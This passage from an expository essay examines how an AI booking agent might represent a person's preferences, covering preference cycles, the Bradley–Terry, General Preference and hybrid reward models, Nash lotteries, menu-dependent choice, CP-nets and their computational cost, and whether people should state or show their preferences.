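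Even if the agent knows that Mara cares about equality, it also can't tell from local comparisons how much she cares, so it has to ask about whole patterns. Suppose there are ten concerts, and it asks whether she would rather give Ana eight tickets and Ben two, or Ana four and Ben six. If equality depends on the number of tickets the worse-off person gets, the first pattern scores 0.4 on equality and the second scores 0.8. On family, they score 0.8 and 0.4. Mara prefers the second pattern exactly when equality has the greater weight, so the agent can learn from a single answer which of the two matters more to her.

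## Cycles and choices that depend on the menu

To weigh equality against family, Mara has to know roughly how much each matters to her. When people don't know this, they sometimes count reasons instead of weighing them. Suppose Mara needs a hotel for the night of the recital, and the agent finds three. She cares about price, quiet and location, and she prefers one hotel to another if it is better on at least two of these criteria.

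| Hotel | Price | Noise at night | Walk to the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | £80 | 60 decibels | 10 minutes |
| Bell | £95 | 40 decibels | 15 minutes |
| Crown | £110 | 50 decibels | 5 minutes |

The Anchor beats the Bell on price and location. The Bell beats the Crown on price and quiet, and the Crown beats the Anchor on quiet and location. Mara therefore prefers the Anchor to the Bell, the Bell to the Crown and the Crown to the Anchor. Her preferences form a *cycle*, which violates transitivity.

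Each criterion ranks the hotels consistently, so the cycle comes from the way Mara combines the criteria. Counting how many criteria favour each hotel ignores how large the differences are. The Anchor would still beat the Bell if the Bell cost only £81. A weighted sum never produces a cycle, because it gives each hotel a single total. At £1 a decibel and £2 a minute, for example, the Anchor costs her the equivalent of £160, the Bell £165 and the Crown £170.

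Real measurements can produce cycles like the one among the three hotels. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on a test covering many academic subjects, using measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. One model beat another if it did better on at least two of three measures, and the paper concludes that cycles are widespread when both accuracy and efficiency count. The criterion was loose, since a subject counted as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models.

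### Why scores cannot represent a cycle

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks one option over another more than half the time only if its score is higher. To match Mara's cycle, all three differences below would have to be positive, but they always cancel out:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

The same proof rules out every other utility function.

Suppose Mara answers many questions about the hotels, equally many for each pair, and picks the winner of each pair 70% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. An agent using it would conclude that she has no preference among the hotels.

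Scores can also fail to fit choices that contain no cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that scores fit only if the strengths of preference around every group of three options add up to zero, where strength is the score difference that would produce the observed choices. If the Anchor beats the Bell by 2 and the Bell beats the Crown by 2, the Anchor has to beat the Crown by 4. If it wins by only 1, the hotels still have a clear order, but no scores fit.

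Any set of strengths splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. Here the scores are 1 for the Anchor, 0 for the Bell and −1 for the Crown, which give the Anchor a lead of 1 over the Bell and 2 over the Crown, and the Bell a lead of 1 over the Crown. In the cyclic part, the Anchor beats the Bell, the Bell beats the Crown and the Crown beats the Anchor, each by 1. The Crown would beat the Anchor overall only if the cyclic part more than doubled. A model that can represent the cyclic part may therefore predict choices better even when nobody's preferences are cyclic.

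### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each option's score with a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two numbers, v = (a, b), which give a point on a plane. To compare option i with option j, the General Preference Model turns i's vector by 90 degrees and multiplies the result by j's:

$$s(i \succ j) = (R\,v_i)\cdot v_j = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

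The probability that the person picks i is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the two options changes only the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities of picking i and j always add up to 1. Some earlier models take both responses as input together and predict a winner. They can also represent cycles, but their prediction may depend on which response comes first.

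If both vectors have length 1, s is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. Place the three hotels 120 degrees apart, with the Anchor at (1, 0), the Bell at (−0.5, 0.866) and the Crown at (−0.5, −0.866). For the first pair,

$$s(A \succ B) = 1 \times 0.866 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.866, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.866}} \approx 0.70.$$

The Crown is another 120 degrees past the Bell, and the Anchor is another 120 degrees past the Crown, so each hotel beats the next about 70% of the time. In practice the model also multiplies s by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 2 would raise the 70% to 85%.

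The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), so that s is the difference between the two values of r. With longer vectors the model can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't require preferences to be transitive. For k options, 2k numbers per option are always enough. But the model still assumes completeness, because it gives every pair one number, and a value of 0 means an even chance whether Mara finds two hotels equally good or can't rank them.

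To test the General Preference Model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset that rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. From these ratings, they built four sets of comparisons in which the preferences formed cycles. The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in each set, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so even a perfectly trained Bradley–Terry model would have reached only about 67%. Because the researchers constructed the cycles themselves, the test shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

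On RewardBench, an ordinary test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Both improved scores are the best of four vector sizes.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with each kind of reward model and had GPT-4-turbo judge the responses. The General Preference Model led to more wins than the Bradley–Terry model in all 12 comparisons, but also to longer responses. After a correction for length, the General Preference Model did worse in 10 of the 12.

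### Adding a score back

Suppose the agent finds a fourth hotel, the Dolphin, that is cheaper, quieter and closer than the other three. With two numbers per hotel, the General Preference Model can no longer represent Mara's preferences. In the model, each hotel beats those that lie less than half a circle anticlockwise from it. For the Dolphin to beat all three, they would all have to lie in the same half circle, but then they would have a clear order and couldn't form a cycle.

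Longer vectors solve this case. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for vectors of any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for an option that beats all its members. Their hybrid model therefore adds a score to the vectors:

$$s(i \succ j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix such as R. If the Dolphin's score is 3, the others' scores are 0 and the cyclic term is never larger than 1, the Dolphin beats every other hotel by at least 2. It then wins at least 88% of the time, however complicated the cycle among the others.

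On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the models first learned to spot the dominant response, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned to spot the dominant response sooner than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The table shows the hybrid model's results on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. The ranges cover different vector sizes.

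| Preference model | Small base model | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 55.3–56.4% | 69.7–70.1% |
| Hybrid | 57.1–57.6% | 70.7–71.0% |

Vectors alone gained almost nothing here, and the hybrid model gained less than two points. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid's results on questions with several equally correct answers. On the larger base model, it scored 74.5% on these questions, while the other two scored 73.5%. All the percentages they report for these questions are multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid probably answered just one more question correctly.

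The cyclic term also includes some of the ordinary ranking unless the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so an agent can't use the size of the cyclic term to measure how circular someone's preferences are.

### Choosing when every option loses to another

An agent that represents Mara's cycle exactly still has to book a room. For each of the three original hotels, Mara prefers one of the other two, so none is optimal or even maximal.

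One way out is to choose by lottery. Imagine a game in which two players each name a hotel, and the player whose hotel Mara prefers wins. Someone who always names the Anchor loses to an opponent who names the Crown. The solution is a mixture of options π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Huang and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues with bringing the idea to language models, under the name *Nash learning from human feedback*.

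For the three hotels, the solution is to give each a one-in-three chance. Against the Anchor, the mixture draws the Anchor itself, the Bell or the Crown equally often, which win 50%, 30% and 70% of the time:

$$P(\text{mixture} \succ A) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.5.$$

The result is the same against the Bell and the Crown, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

If the margins differ, the mixture gives the hotels different chances. Suppose Mara picks the Anchor over the Bell 90% of the time, the Bell over the Crown 60% and the Crown over the Anchor 60%. The mixture then gives the Crown a two-thirds chance and the other two a sixth each. Each hotel's share is proportional to the margin between the *other* two. The Crown's share is large because it loses only to the Bell, which the mixture rarely picks because the Bell loses so heavily to the Anchor.

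Training methods approach such a mixture by repeatedly making a response more likely if it tends to beat the model's current responses. If the preferences form a cycle, the model may keep moving from the Anchor to the Crown to the Bell and back. The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove for their methods apply to the average over all rounds. The bound on that average's distance from equilibrium shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

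Mara's preferences may support the lottery as a procedure, because no other procedure beats it on average, but they don't support the particular booking it produces. Suppose it draws the Anchor. Mara can point out that the Crown was available and that she prefers it, and the agent can only answer that she would have had a similar complaint about any other hotel. This is worse than tossing a coin between the flight and the train, where she didn't prefer the other ticket to the one she got.

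The agent could relax the test and choose from the smallest group of hotels whose members all beat every hotel outside it. This would exclude a fourth hotel that was worse than the others on every criterion, and the agent could truthfully explain why. But her preferences would not help the agent choose within the group.

### One person's cycle and a crowd's

The lottery is easier to defend when the cycle comes from several people. Suppose Mara, Tom and Ana are travelling together and will stay in the same hotel. Mara cares only about price and ranks the hotels Anchor, Bell, Crown. Tom cares only about quiet and ranks them Bell, Crown, Anchor. Ana cares only about location and ranks them Crown, Anchor, Bell. Two of the three prefer the Anchor to the Bell, two prefer the Bell to the Crown, and two prefer the Crown to the Anchor, so the group has a cycle although none of its members does. An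 equal lottery is at least fair, because it gives each of them a one-in-three chance of their favourite.

The arithmetic is the same as for Mara's three criteria, but while Mara can resolve the cycle by deciding that quiet matters more to her than location, no member of the group can decide that for the others. An agent acting for Tom alone should book the Bell, and it would serve him badly if it had learned its preferences from the whole group's votes. Engineers often train a reward model on comparisons pooled from many people, so a cycle in those data may not appear in any one person's preferences.

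The percentages can sometimes show that a crowd is not the whole explanation. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "Anchor over Bell", "Bell over Crown" and "Crown over Anchor", so in a crowd of people with transitive rankings, the shares agreeing with each statement add up to at most 200%. For Mara, Tom and Ana, the total is exactly 200%. The three vectors 120 degrees apart give about 70% each, or about 211% in total, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. Somebody's own preferences would have to be cyclic, or people would have to use different rankings for different pairs. Either explanation, a crowd or cyclic preferences, could produce a total below 200%.

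A single respondent's choices can also resemble those of a group whose members rank the options differently. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models to choose between pairs of items. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. For nearly every model and task, one ranking with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better.

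It also took several rankings to account for some models' answers about which of two US cities has more people, a question with only one right answer, so those rankings may not be rival sets of values. The human answers to the car dilemmas required the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings, but they came from many people, so they don't show that any one person has more than one ranking.

Mara could still resemble these models. If she is tired on some days and short of money on others, her answers taken together may form a cycle that she never holds at any one time. The agent should then ask what this trip is like instead of averaging over all her trips.

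### Whether an agent should honour a cycle

The usual argument against honouring cycles is another money pump. Suppose Mara has a room at the Bell. Her agent pays £1 to switch her to the Anchor, £1 to switch her to the Crown, and £1 to switch her back to the Bell, and each time she prefers the new hotel to the one she is leaving. She ends up with the room she started with and £3 less. An agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid these losses without going against any of its preferences, but an agent with a cycle can stop them only by refusing a switch to a hotel Mara prefers.

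There is also evidence that many apparent cycles begin as gaps. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment decisions. In each round, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out, and the prices of the accounts changed between rounds. If someone chose one allocation when they could have afforded another, this suggests that they considered the chosen one at least as good.

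Only 20 of the 154 people were consistent. The other 134 all reversed themselves directly at least once, choosing x when they could have had y and y when they could have had x. Dembo and colleagues read these reversals as incompleteness, because a person who always maximises a complete preference never makes one, even if that preference is intransitive. Only 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no direct reversal, which point to intransitivity. The pattern was very similar in another experiment, where 168 people knew the exact odds.

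The experiment needed three accounts to distinguish longer cycles from direct reversals. With only two, anyone who has a longer cycle must also have a direct reversal.

Carelessness would also produce reversals, so incompleteness is not the only explanation. The inconsistencies were also small. For the typical person, cutting every budget by 3.6% would have removed them all. An agent that finds a cycle in someone's choices should suspect that the person has no settled preference between some of the options, or chose carelessly, before concluding that they firmly hold all three preferences. The headset experiment supports this, since indecisive people made fewer circular choices when they could defer.

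Some engineers already treat cycles as faults in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way of preparing comparisons for reward models. Labels are corrected or given less weight if they form cycles that contradict a set of answers checked by people. This is sensible for pooled labels on questions with a better and a worse answer. According to the paper, the same data could also train models that allow cycles.

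An agent that corrects a cycle in one person's tastes can end up making the choice for them. To remove Mara's cycle, the agent has to reverse one of her three judgments, and the one it reverses determines which hotel ranks first. If it reverses her preference for the Crown over the Anchor, the Anchor ranks first. If it reverses the Anchor over the Bell, the Bell does, and if it reverses the Bell over the Crown, the Crown does.

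Her three judgments remain useful unless all three hotels are available. If the Crown is full, she prefers the Anchor to the Bell, and that justifies booking the Anchor. A score would misrank or tie at least one of the three pairs. So the agent has a good reason to store the cycle, but not to keep paying for switches because of it. When all three hotels have rooms, it should show Mara that her preferences form a cycle and ask how much she would pay for a quieter night or a shorter walk. If she can answer, her answer resolves the cycle. If she can't, she probably has no settled view of the trade-off, and the agent can offer her the choice or the lottery.

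### The last apple

In every model so far, the comparison between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Sen gives an example where the other options matter. A dinner guest who would like an apple finds only one left in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

A person might take nothing (x) when a basket holds one apple (y), but take y when the basket also holds a second apple (z). No utility function over x, y and z fits both choices, because x would have to score higher than y to explain the first, and y would have to score at least as high as x to explain the second. The General Preference Model cannot fit them either, because the choices contain no cycle for it to learn and it compares x and y the same way whether or not z is in the basket.

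The standard reply is that the guest faces two different outcomes: taking the last apple, and taking an apple while leaving one for somebody else. Broome's rule about when to split an outcome allows this, because good manners are a reason to prefer one to the other. An ordinary utility function then fits the guest's choices. Taking an apple while leaving one scores highest, then taking nothing, then taking the last apple.

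This seems right for the apple, but the agent can no longer score an option until it knows the rest of the menu. Some comparisons also become impossible to observe, since no basket offers both the last apple and one of two apples. The agent would have to ask the guest about them or infer them from her reasons.

An agent's model may also need to distinguish outcomes by who chose them. The guest might happily eat the last apple if the host put it on her plate. Similarly, "Mara gets the last front-row seat" may be too coarse a description. Mara may be delighted if her sister gives her the seat, but embarrassed if her agent grabs it the moment booking opens, before her mother has had a chance.

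### One ranking with a changing threshold

An experiment in *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) appears to show that nearly everyone's preferences depend on the menu. In a Paris laboratory, 180 people chose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. They saw all 11 menus of two or more tasks and could select as many tasks as they liked from each. They earned a bonus of one cent for selecting everything on a menu, or a proportional fraction of a cent for selecting part of it. This gave them a small reason to select all the tasks they were indifferent between, instead of just one. A random draw from the selected tasks decided which one they might have to do.

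| Model of the person | Share of people it fits |
|---|---|
| Complete and transitive preferences | 40% |
| Preferences that may have gaps | 42% |
| One ranking, with a threshold that can only grow with the menu | 57% |
| One ranking, with a threshold that depends on the menu | 91% |
| One ranking, with a threshold that depends on the menu and the tasks compared | 96% |

In the last three models, the person's preferences don't change at all. Each task has a fixed utility u, and the person selects every task that comes close enough to the others. What counts as close enough, t, can vary with the menu S:

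$$c(S) = \{x \in S : u(x) + t(x, y, S) \geq u(y) \text{ for every } y \in S\}.$$

Since t is never negative, the task with the highest utility on a menu always qualifies. The most flexible model imposes no other restriction, and it fits a person if the four tasks can be ranked so that the person's selections from each menu include the highest-ranked task on that menu.

That requirement is weak when people may select several tasks, and anyone who always selected everything would meet it automatically. Bouacida left out the nine people who did so, and reports that the model is still far from fitting all possible data. When people can select only one task per menu, the threshold has no effect, and the model fits exactly the same people as ordinary preferences do. Both fit 57% of the 51 people who had to choose that way, 17 of whom were also among the 180.

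The model can't represent Sen's dinner guest. She takes an apple when the basket holds two, so taking nothing can't rank first. She leaves the apple when it is the only one, so an apple can't rank first either. The 96% is therefore not evidence that people's preferences change with the menu, as hers seem to. It fits better with the view that most people have a single ranking and apply it with varying precision.

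Mara's answers can seem to conflict even when her preferences haven't changed. Suppose she marks both the 9:00 and the 9:30 train as fine on a list of ten, but only the 9:00 when the agent offers just those two. The agent can explain both answers with a single ranking that puts the 9:00 first, if it treats her first answer as a sign that the 9:30 was close enough to the 9:00 to be fine.

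## What richer preferences cost a decision procedure

A list ranking every trip Mara could take would be much longer than a list ranking ten trains. If a trip has ten yes/no attributes, such as whether it includes a hotel room or a window seat, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trips. An additive score can rank them all with only ten weights. The table shows how much an agent must store to be able to represent any preferences of a given kind.

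| Preferences the model can hold | Bits for 1,024 trips |
|---|---|
| Additive scores, at 32 bits per weight | 320 |
| Any ranking without ties | about 8,769 |
| Any transitive preferences, with gaps allowed | at least 262,144 |
| Any strict preference on each pair, with cycles allowed | 523,776 |

The second figure is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024!, the number of possible rankings. The third comes from dividing the trips into two groups of 512 and supposing that Mara either prefers a trip in the first group to one in the second or can't rank the two. Any pattern of these 512 × 512 judgments is transitive, so the agent needs a separate bit for each. If cycles are allowed, Mara can prefer either trip in each of the 523,776 pairs, regardless of her other preferences.

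The largest of these models takes up only 64 kilobytes, which any phone can store. Getting the information from Mara is harder. A yes/no answer supplies at most one bit, and an arbitrary ranking takes 8,769 bits, so at ten seconds per answer she would need more than 24 hours to convey one. With twenty attributes, a ranking would take about 19 million bits. A bare list of comparisons also gives little or no guidance in new situations, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. They think utility functions are useful in practice largely because engineers make them compact, and that any alternative should be compact too.

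### A preference network for Mara's evening

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, saves space by recording which attributes affect preferences over which others. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) ask a person to name each attribute's parents, which are the other attributes that affect which of its values she prefers. She then states her preference among the attribute's values for each combination of its parents' values, other things being equal. Suppose Mara's agent is planning her evening again, and has to decide about a suitcase as well as dinner and a hotel room.

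| Attribute | Parent | Mara's preference, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner | none | Dinner |
| Hotel room | Dinner | A room if she has dinner, no room if she doesn't |
| Suitcase | Hotel room | A suitcase if she has a room, no suitcase if she doesn't |

These five statements cover eight outcomes. Ten attributes with at most two parents each would need at most 40 statements, but each additional yes/no parent doubles the size of an attribute's table.

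The agent can find the best outcome quickly, in time that grows in proportion to the number of attributes. It works from parent attributes to their children and gives each one the value Mara prefers, given what it has already chosen. It picks dinner, then a room, then a suitcase. If the restaurant cancels, the agent sets dinner to "no", then chooses no room and no suitcase.

Comparing two particular outcomes can take longer. Suppose the agent finds two packages. Package A includes dinner and a room, but she can't bring a suitcase. Package B includes a room and lets her bring a suitcase, but there is no dinner. To show that Mara prefers A, the agent starts from B and looks for a chain of single changes that her statements count as improvements:

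1. Without dinner, she prefers no room, so the agent removes the room.
2. Without a room, she prefers no suitcase, so it removes the suitcase.
3. She prefers having dinner, so it adds dinner.
4. With dinner, she prefers a room, so it adds the room again.

The result is A. Both packages include a room, but every chain from B to A must remove it and add it back, because leaving the suitcase behind is an improvement only when there is no room. An agent that changed only the attributes that differ between the packages would never find a chain. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, if the network contains no loops, a chain of improvements leads from one outcome to another if and only if the second is better in every ranking that fits the statements.

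This network ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of outcomes. It doesn't rank an evening with none of the three against one with dinner and a suitcase but no room. Mara may find those two incomparable, or she may have a clear preference that doesn't follow from her five statements. A CP-net can leave pairs unranked, but it doesn't record the reason.

### When comparisons become intractable

For yes/no attributes, the difficulty of a comparison depends on the shape of the network. If each attribute has at most one parent, as in Mara's network, the time grows with the square of the number of attributes. If attributes can have several parents, the problem can become NP-complete, and no known method for such problems is fast in every case. Boutilier and colleagues show that this happens even when every attribute has only a few parents and there is at most one path from one attribute to another.

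Comparing outcomes is harder still when the network has loops. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) proves that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Even the shortest chain of improvements from one outcome to another can be too long to write out. Checking that a network with loops is consistent is equally hard. A network is consistent if no chain of improvements leads from an outcome back to itself, which is always the case without loops.

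Both papers relate these results to planning. Each preference statement works like an action that a robot may take only under certain conditions, and a chain of improvements works like a plan. Comparing two outcomes in a CP-net can therefore be much harder than comparing two additive scores, because the agent may have to search for such a chain instead of just adding up weights.

This matters little with ten attributes, because a computer can check all 1,024 outcomes and 5,120 possible changes in the network. But forty attributes produce about a trillion outcomes.

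An agent can often choose without making hard comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues give a shortcut for networks without loops. The agent finds the attributes that differ between two options while every attribute above them in the network is the same. If one option has the preferred value on all of these, the agent may place that option first. For packages A and B, the only such attribute is dinner, so A goes first. Applying this rule to every pair on a list gives an order in which no option comes before one that beats it, so the top option is maximal.

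However, the shortcut also ranks the evening with dinner and a suitcase above the evening with nothing, the one pair the network doesn't rank. The agent gets the same answer whether Mara has a preference or her statements leave the matter open. It can use the shortcut to choose, but it needs the slower search to tell her truthfully that she prefers its choice to some alternative. So in these networks, explaining choices accounts for most of the computation.

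### Whether networks need loops

A network without loops is easier to use, but Goldsmith and colleagues report the view that such networks can't capture human preferences even in some simple domains. Their example is a diner who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. The preferred dish depends on the wine and vice versa, so each attribute is a parent of the other. No network without a loop can represent these preferences, although the preferences themselves contain no cycle.

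Mara's wish to fly one way and take the train the other has the same form. A designer might try to avoid the loop by recording that she is indifferent about the outward journey and prefers to return by the other vehicle. With FT again standing for flying out and taking the train back, the statements imply

$$FT \succ FF \sim TF \succ TT \sim FT,$$

so FT would be better than itself. The mistake is in the first statement. She doesn't mind which way she flies, but once the return journey is fixed, she does mind how she travels out.

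Boutilier and colleagues defend networks without loops. They found such networks natural for arranging web pages and medical records, and had difficulty inventing reasonable examples with loops, because a loop implies that all its attributes are equally important. They also note that a designer can merge the attributes in a loop. This works well for Mara's two journeys, which become a single attribute with the values FT, TF, FF and TT, but merging ten yes/no attributes would bring back a table of 1,024 values. Goldsmith and colleagues seem right that simple preferences can need loops, and merging is a reasonable fix as long as the loops are small.

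Choosing for a group adds more computation. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) studies groups in which each person has a network without loops and every comparison has a reasonably short proof. Checking whether everyone prefers one outcome to another is NP-complete, and so is checking whether a majority does. Checking whether some outcome is everyone's favourite is easy, because the agent can quickly find each person's best outcome and compare them. Deciding whether a majority prefers one outcome to each of the others is harder than NP-complete, under standard assumptions. An agent booking for Mara, Tom and Ana may therefore use most of its computation to prove that its choice has majority support.

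### Utilities that are too hard to maximise

Preferences can be complete and transitive but still hard to act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Camara for the point that many utility functions are intractable to maximise coherently. Some are hard even to compute. In their example, a person prefers road networks on which a travelling salesperson could visit every town for less than some fixed cost, but checking whether a particular network meets that condition would generally take a great deal of computation.

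Suppose Mara wants a rail pass only if it lets her visit twenty cities and return home for under £500 in extra fares. She can state that preference in one sentence, but checking whether the pass meets it can take a very long calculation. If her home is one of the twenty cities, there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, different round trips to consider.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that intractable utility functions are less plausible as models of human preferences, because people have limited time and computing power too. This is a good reason to doubt that Mara chooses by maximising such a function, but a weaker reason to leave her wish out of the agent's model, since people often hire help for tasks they can't do themselves. The results also concern the worst case. An agent that finds one tour under £500 has shown that the pass meets her condition and needn't examine other tours. Showing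 that no such tour exists is usually much harder.

### Telling an agent or showing it

Mara can give the agent information about her preferences by describing them or by making choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two. With real money at stake, 267 people chose between gambles in 13 pairs and then, while able to see those choices, wrote instructions for an AI agent that might make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang measured how many of these an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted correctly.

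| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the person's own instructions, while two from easy questions raised the rate only to 68%. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%. The language model therefore seems to have used the choices about as well as a method designed for the purpose.

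The agent's trouble with instructions came mostly from what people wrote. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI-written ones averaged 1,546. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it had a match rate of 71% with its own instructions and 74% with Claude's. Written instructions can evidently hold the information if the writer includes it.

The agent that saw people's choices was more accurate for 46% of them, and the one that read their instructions was more accurate for 28%. Ellis and Huang also asked people which agent should decide for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing. Mara's agent should therefore not rely on her to know whether her choices or her instructions would be the better guide.

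The gambles consisted of amounts and probabilities, and everyone had to pick one from each pair, so no one could report a gap in their preferences. This setting favours choices over words. Mara could better convey her promise, or her wish to treat Ana and Ben equally, in words, because separate choices might never reveal either. A sensible agent would learn rules, reasons and gaps from what Mara tells it, and use her choices to infer trade-offs such as how much she will pay for a shorter trip.

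### Checking how an agent reads a text

Words can express almost any of the distinctions discussed so far, including "I can't rank these two". But the preference relation a text encodes depends on the model that interprets it. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the instructions and the choices. When the two pointed to different gambles, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If Mara's agent switched to another language model, the same notes about her could therefore lead to different bookings. A weighted sum or a CP-net doesn't have this problem, because every program that applies its rules correctly produces the same comparisons.

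One way to check an agent's reading of someone's preferences is to have it state its inferences for the person to correct. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with about 900 people, who each made 20 choices about either moral dilemmas or films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The method then matched each dimension to a direction in the space of the preference model's 4,096 features. After each choice, some participants saw what the model would infer, for example that they loved emotional depth, and could correct it.

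Even without corrections, a model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted a person's other choices more accurately than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. This shows that choosing the right ten dimensions improves accuracy, but not whether using ten is better than using all 4,096.

Letting people correct the inferences had mixed effects on accuracy. When people could change the strength of an inference, accuracy rose by another 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. When they could only keep or remove an inference, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on dilemmas but didn't improve on films. People in that last group still preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one.

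So Mara's approval of a summary isn't enough to show that the agent will choose well for her. The agent should also test the summary on choices it hasn't seen, and on cases where two readings of her words would lead to different bookings. Suppose she writes that she will pay a reasonable amount extra to avoid flying, which could mean up to £60 more or up to half the fare again. If the flight is £90, the first reading allows a train costing up to £150 and the second allows one up to £135. Both allow a £120 train, so the agent should ask her about a £140 train, which only the first allows. If she can't decide, both readings were more precise than her preference.

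### When a simple model is wrong for everyone

Any storage, computing or questions that a simple model saves must be weighed against the mistakes it makes. Suppose there are trains at 6:00, 9:00 and noon, and Mara, Tom and Ana all like the 9:00 best, then the noon train, then the 6:00. An agent that scores trains by multiplying the departure hour by a weight can't reproduce this ranking, because a positive weight puts the noon train first and a negative weight puts the 6:00 first. Either way, it reverses a preference that all three people share. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example of the same form, in which a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings of three options.

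Training can fail to find a suitable reward even when the model can express one. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues, who assumed that each person's ranking fits some linear reward. Under that assumption, at least one linear reward respects every unanimous preference, but the usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model can select one that reverses some of these preferences. According to a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy, polynomial rewards of limited degree don't solve the problem, though unanimous preferences are preserved if the comparisons cover the features evenly.

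To measure how far people's preferences are from linear, Nasipuri and colleagues let the reward of each option deviate from the weighted sum. They then find the smallest total deviation that respects all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. In the train example, a small bonus for the 9:00 would be enough. The bonuses can't help with options the model hasn't seen, so a second version of the method also tries to minimize how many of these preferences the weighted sum itself reverses.

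They tested this on a dataset in which groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements. For 500 questions, with 768 features per statement, an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The new method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. Both produced linear rewards from the same features, so most of the Bradley–Terry model's mistakes came from the fitting method. These figures cover only the comparisons used to fit the rewards, so they don't show how well either method would do on new statements.

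Extra features also make a linear reward more flexible. With d features, it can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 options unless their feature values line up, as departure times do. Adding a second feature for the distance from 9:00 would allow all six rankings of the three trains. With 4,096 features, it could fit any ranking of 4,097 options, and twenty choices would leave a vast range of weights that fit equally well.

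### When a flexible model has too little data

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a simplified case to compare a flexible model with one that scores each response, when both are given the same answers. There are K responses, and people answer n questions about each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The probability of preferring response i to response j is ½ + r_i − r_j, where r_i is the score of response i, so one score per response is enough to describe the true probabilities.

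One learner estimates the probability for each pair separately. The other uses all the answers about a response to estimate its score. With probability at least 1 − δ, their largest errors are at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}.$$

For 16 responses, 100 answers per pair and δ = 0.05, the first limit is about 21 percentage points and the second about 9. For 100 responses, they are about 25 and 4. The ratio of the first to the second grows roughly with the square root of K, because the second learner can use K − 1 sets of answers about each response.

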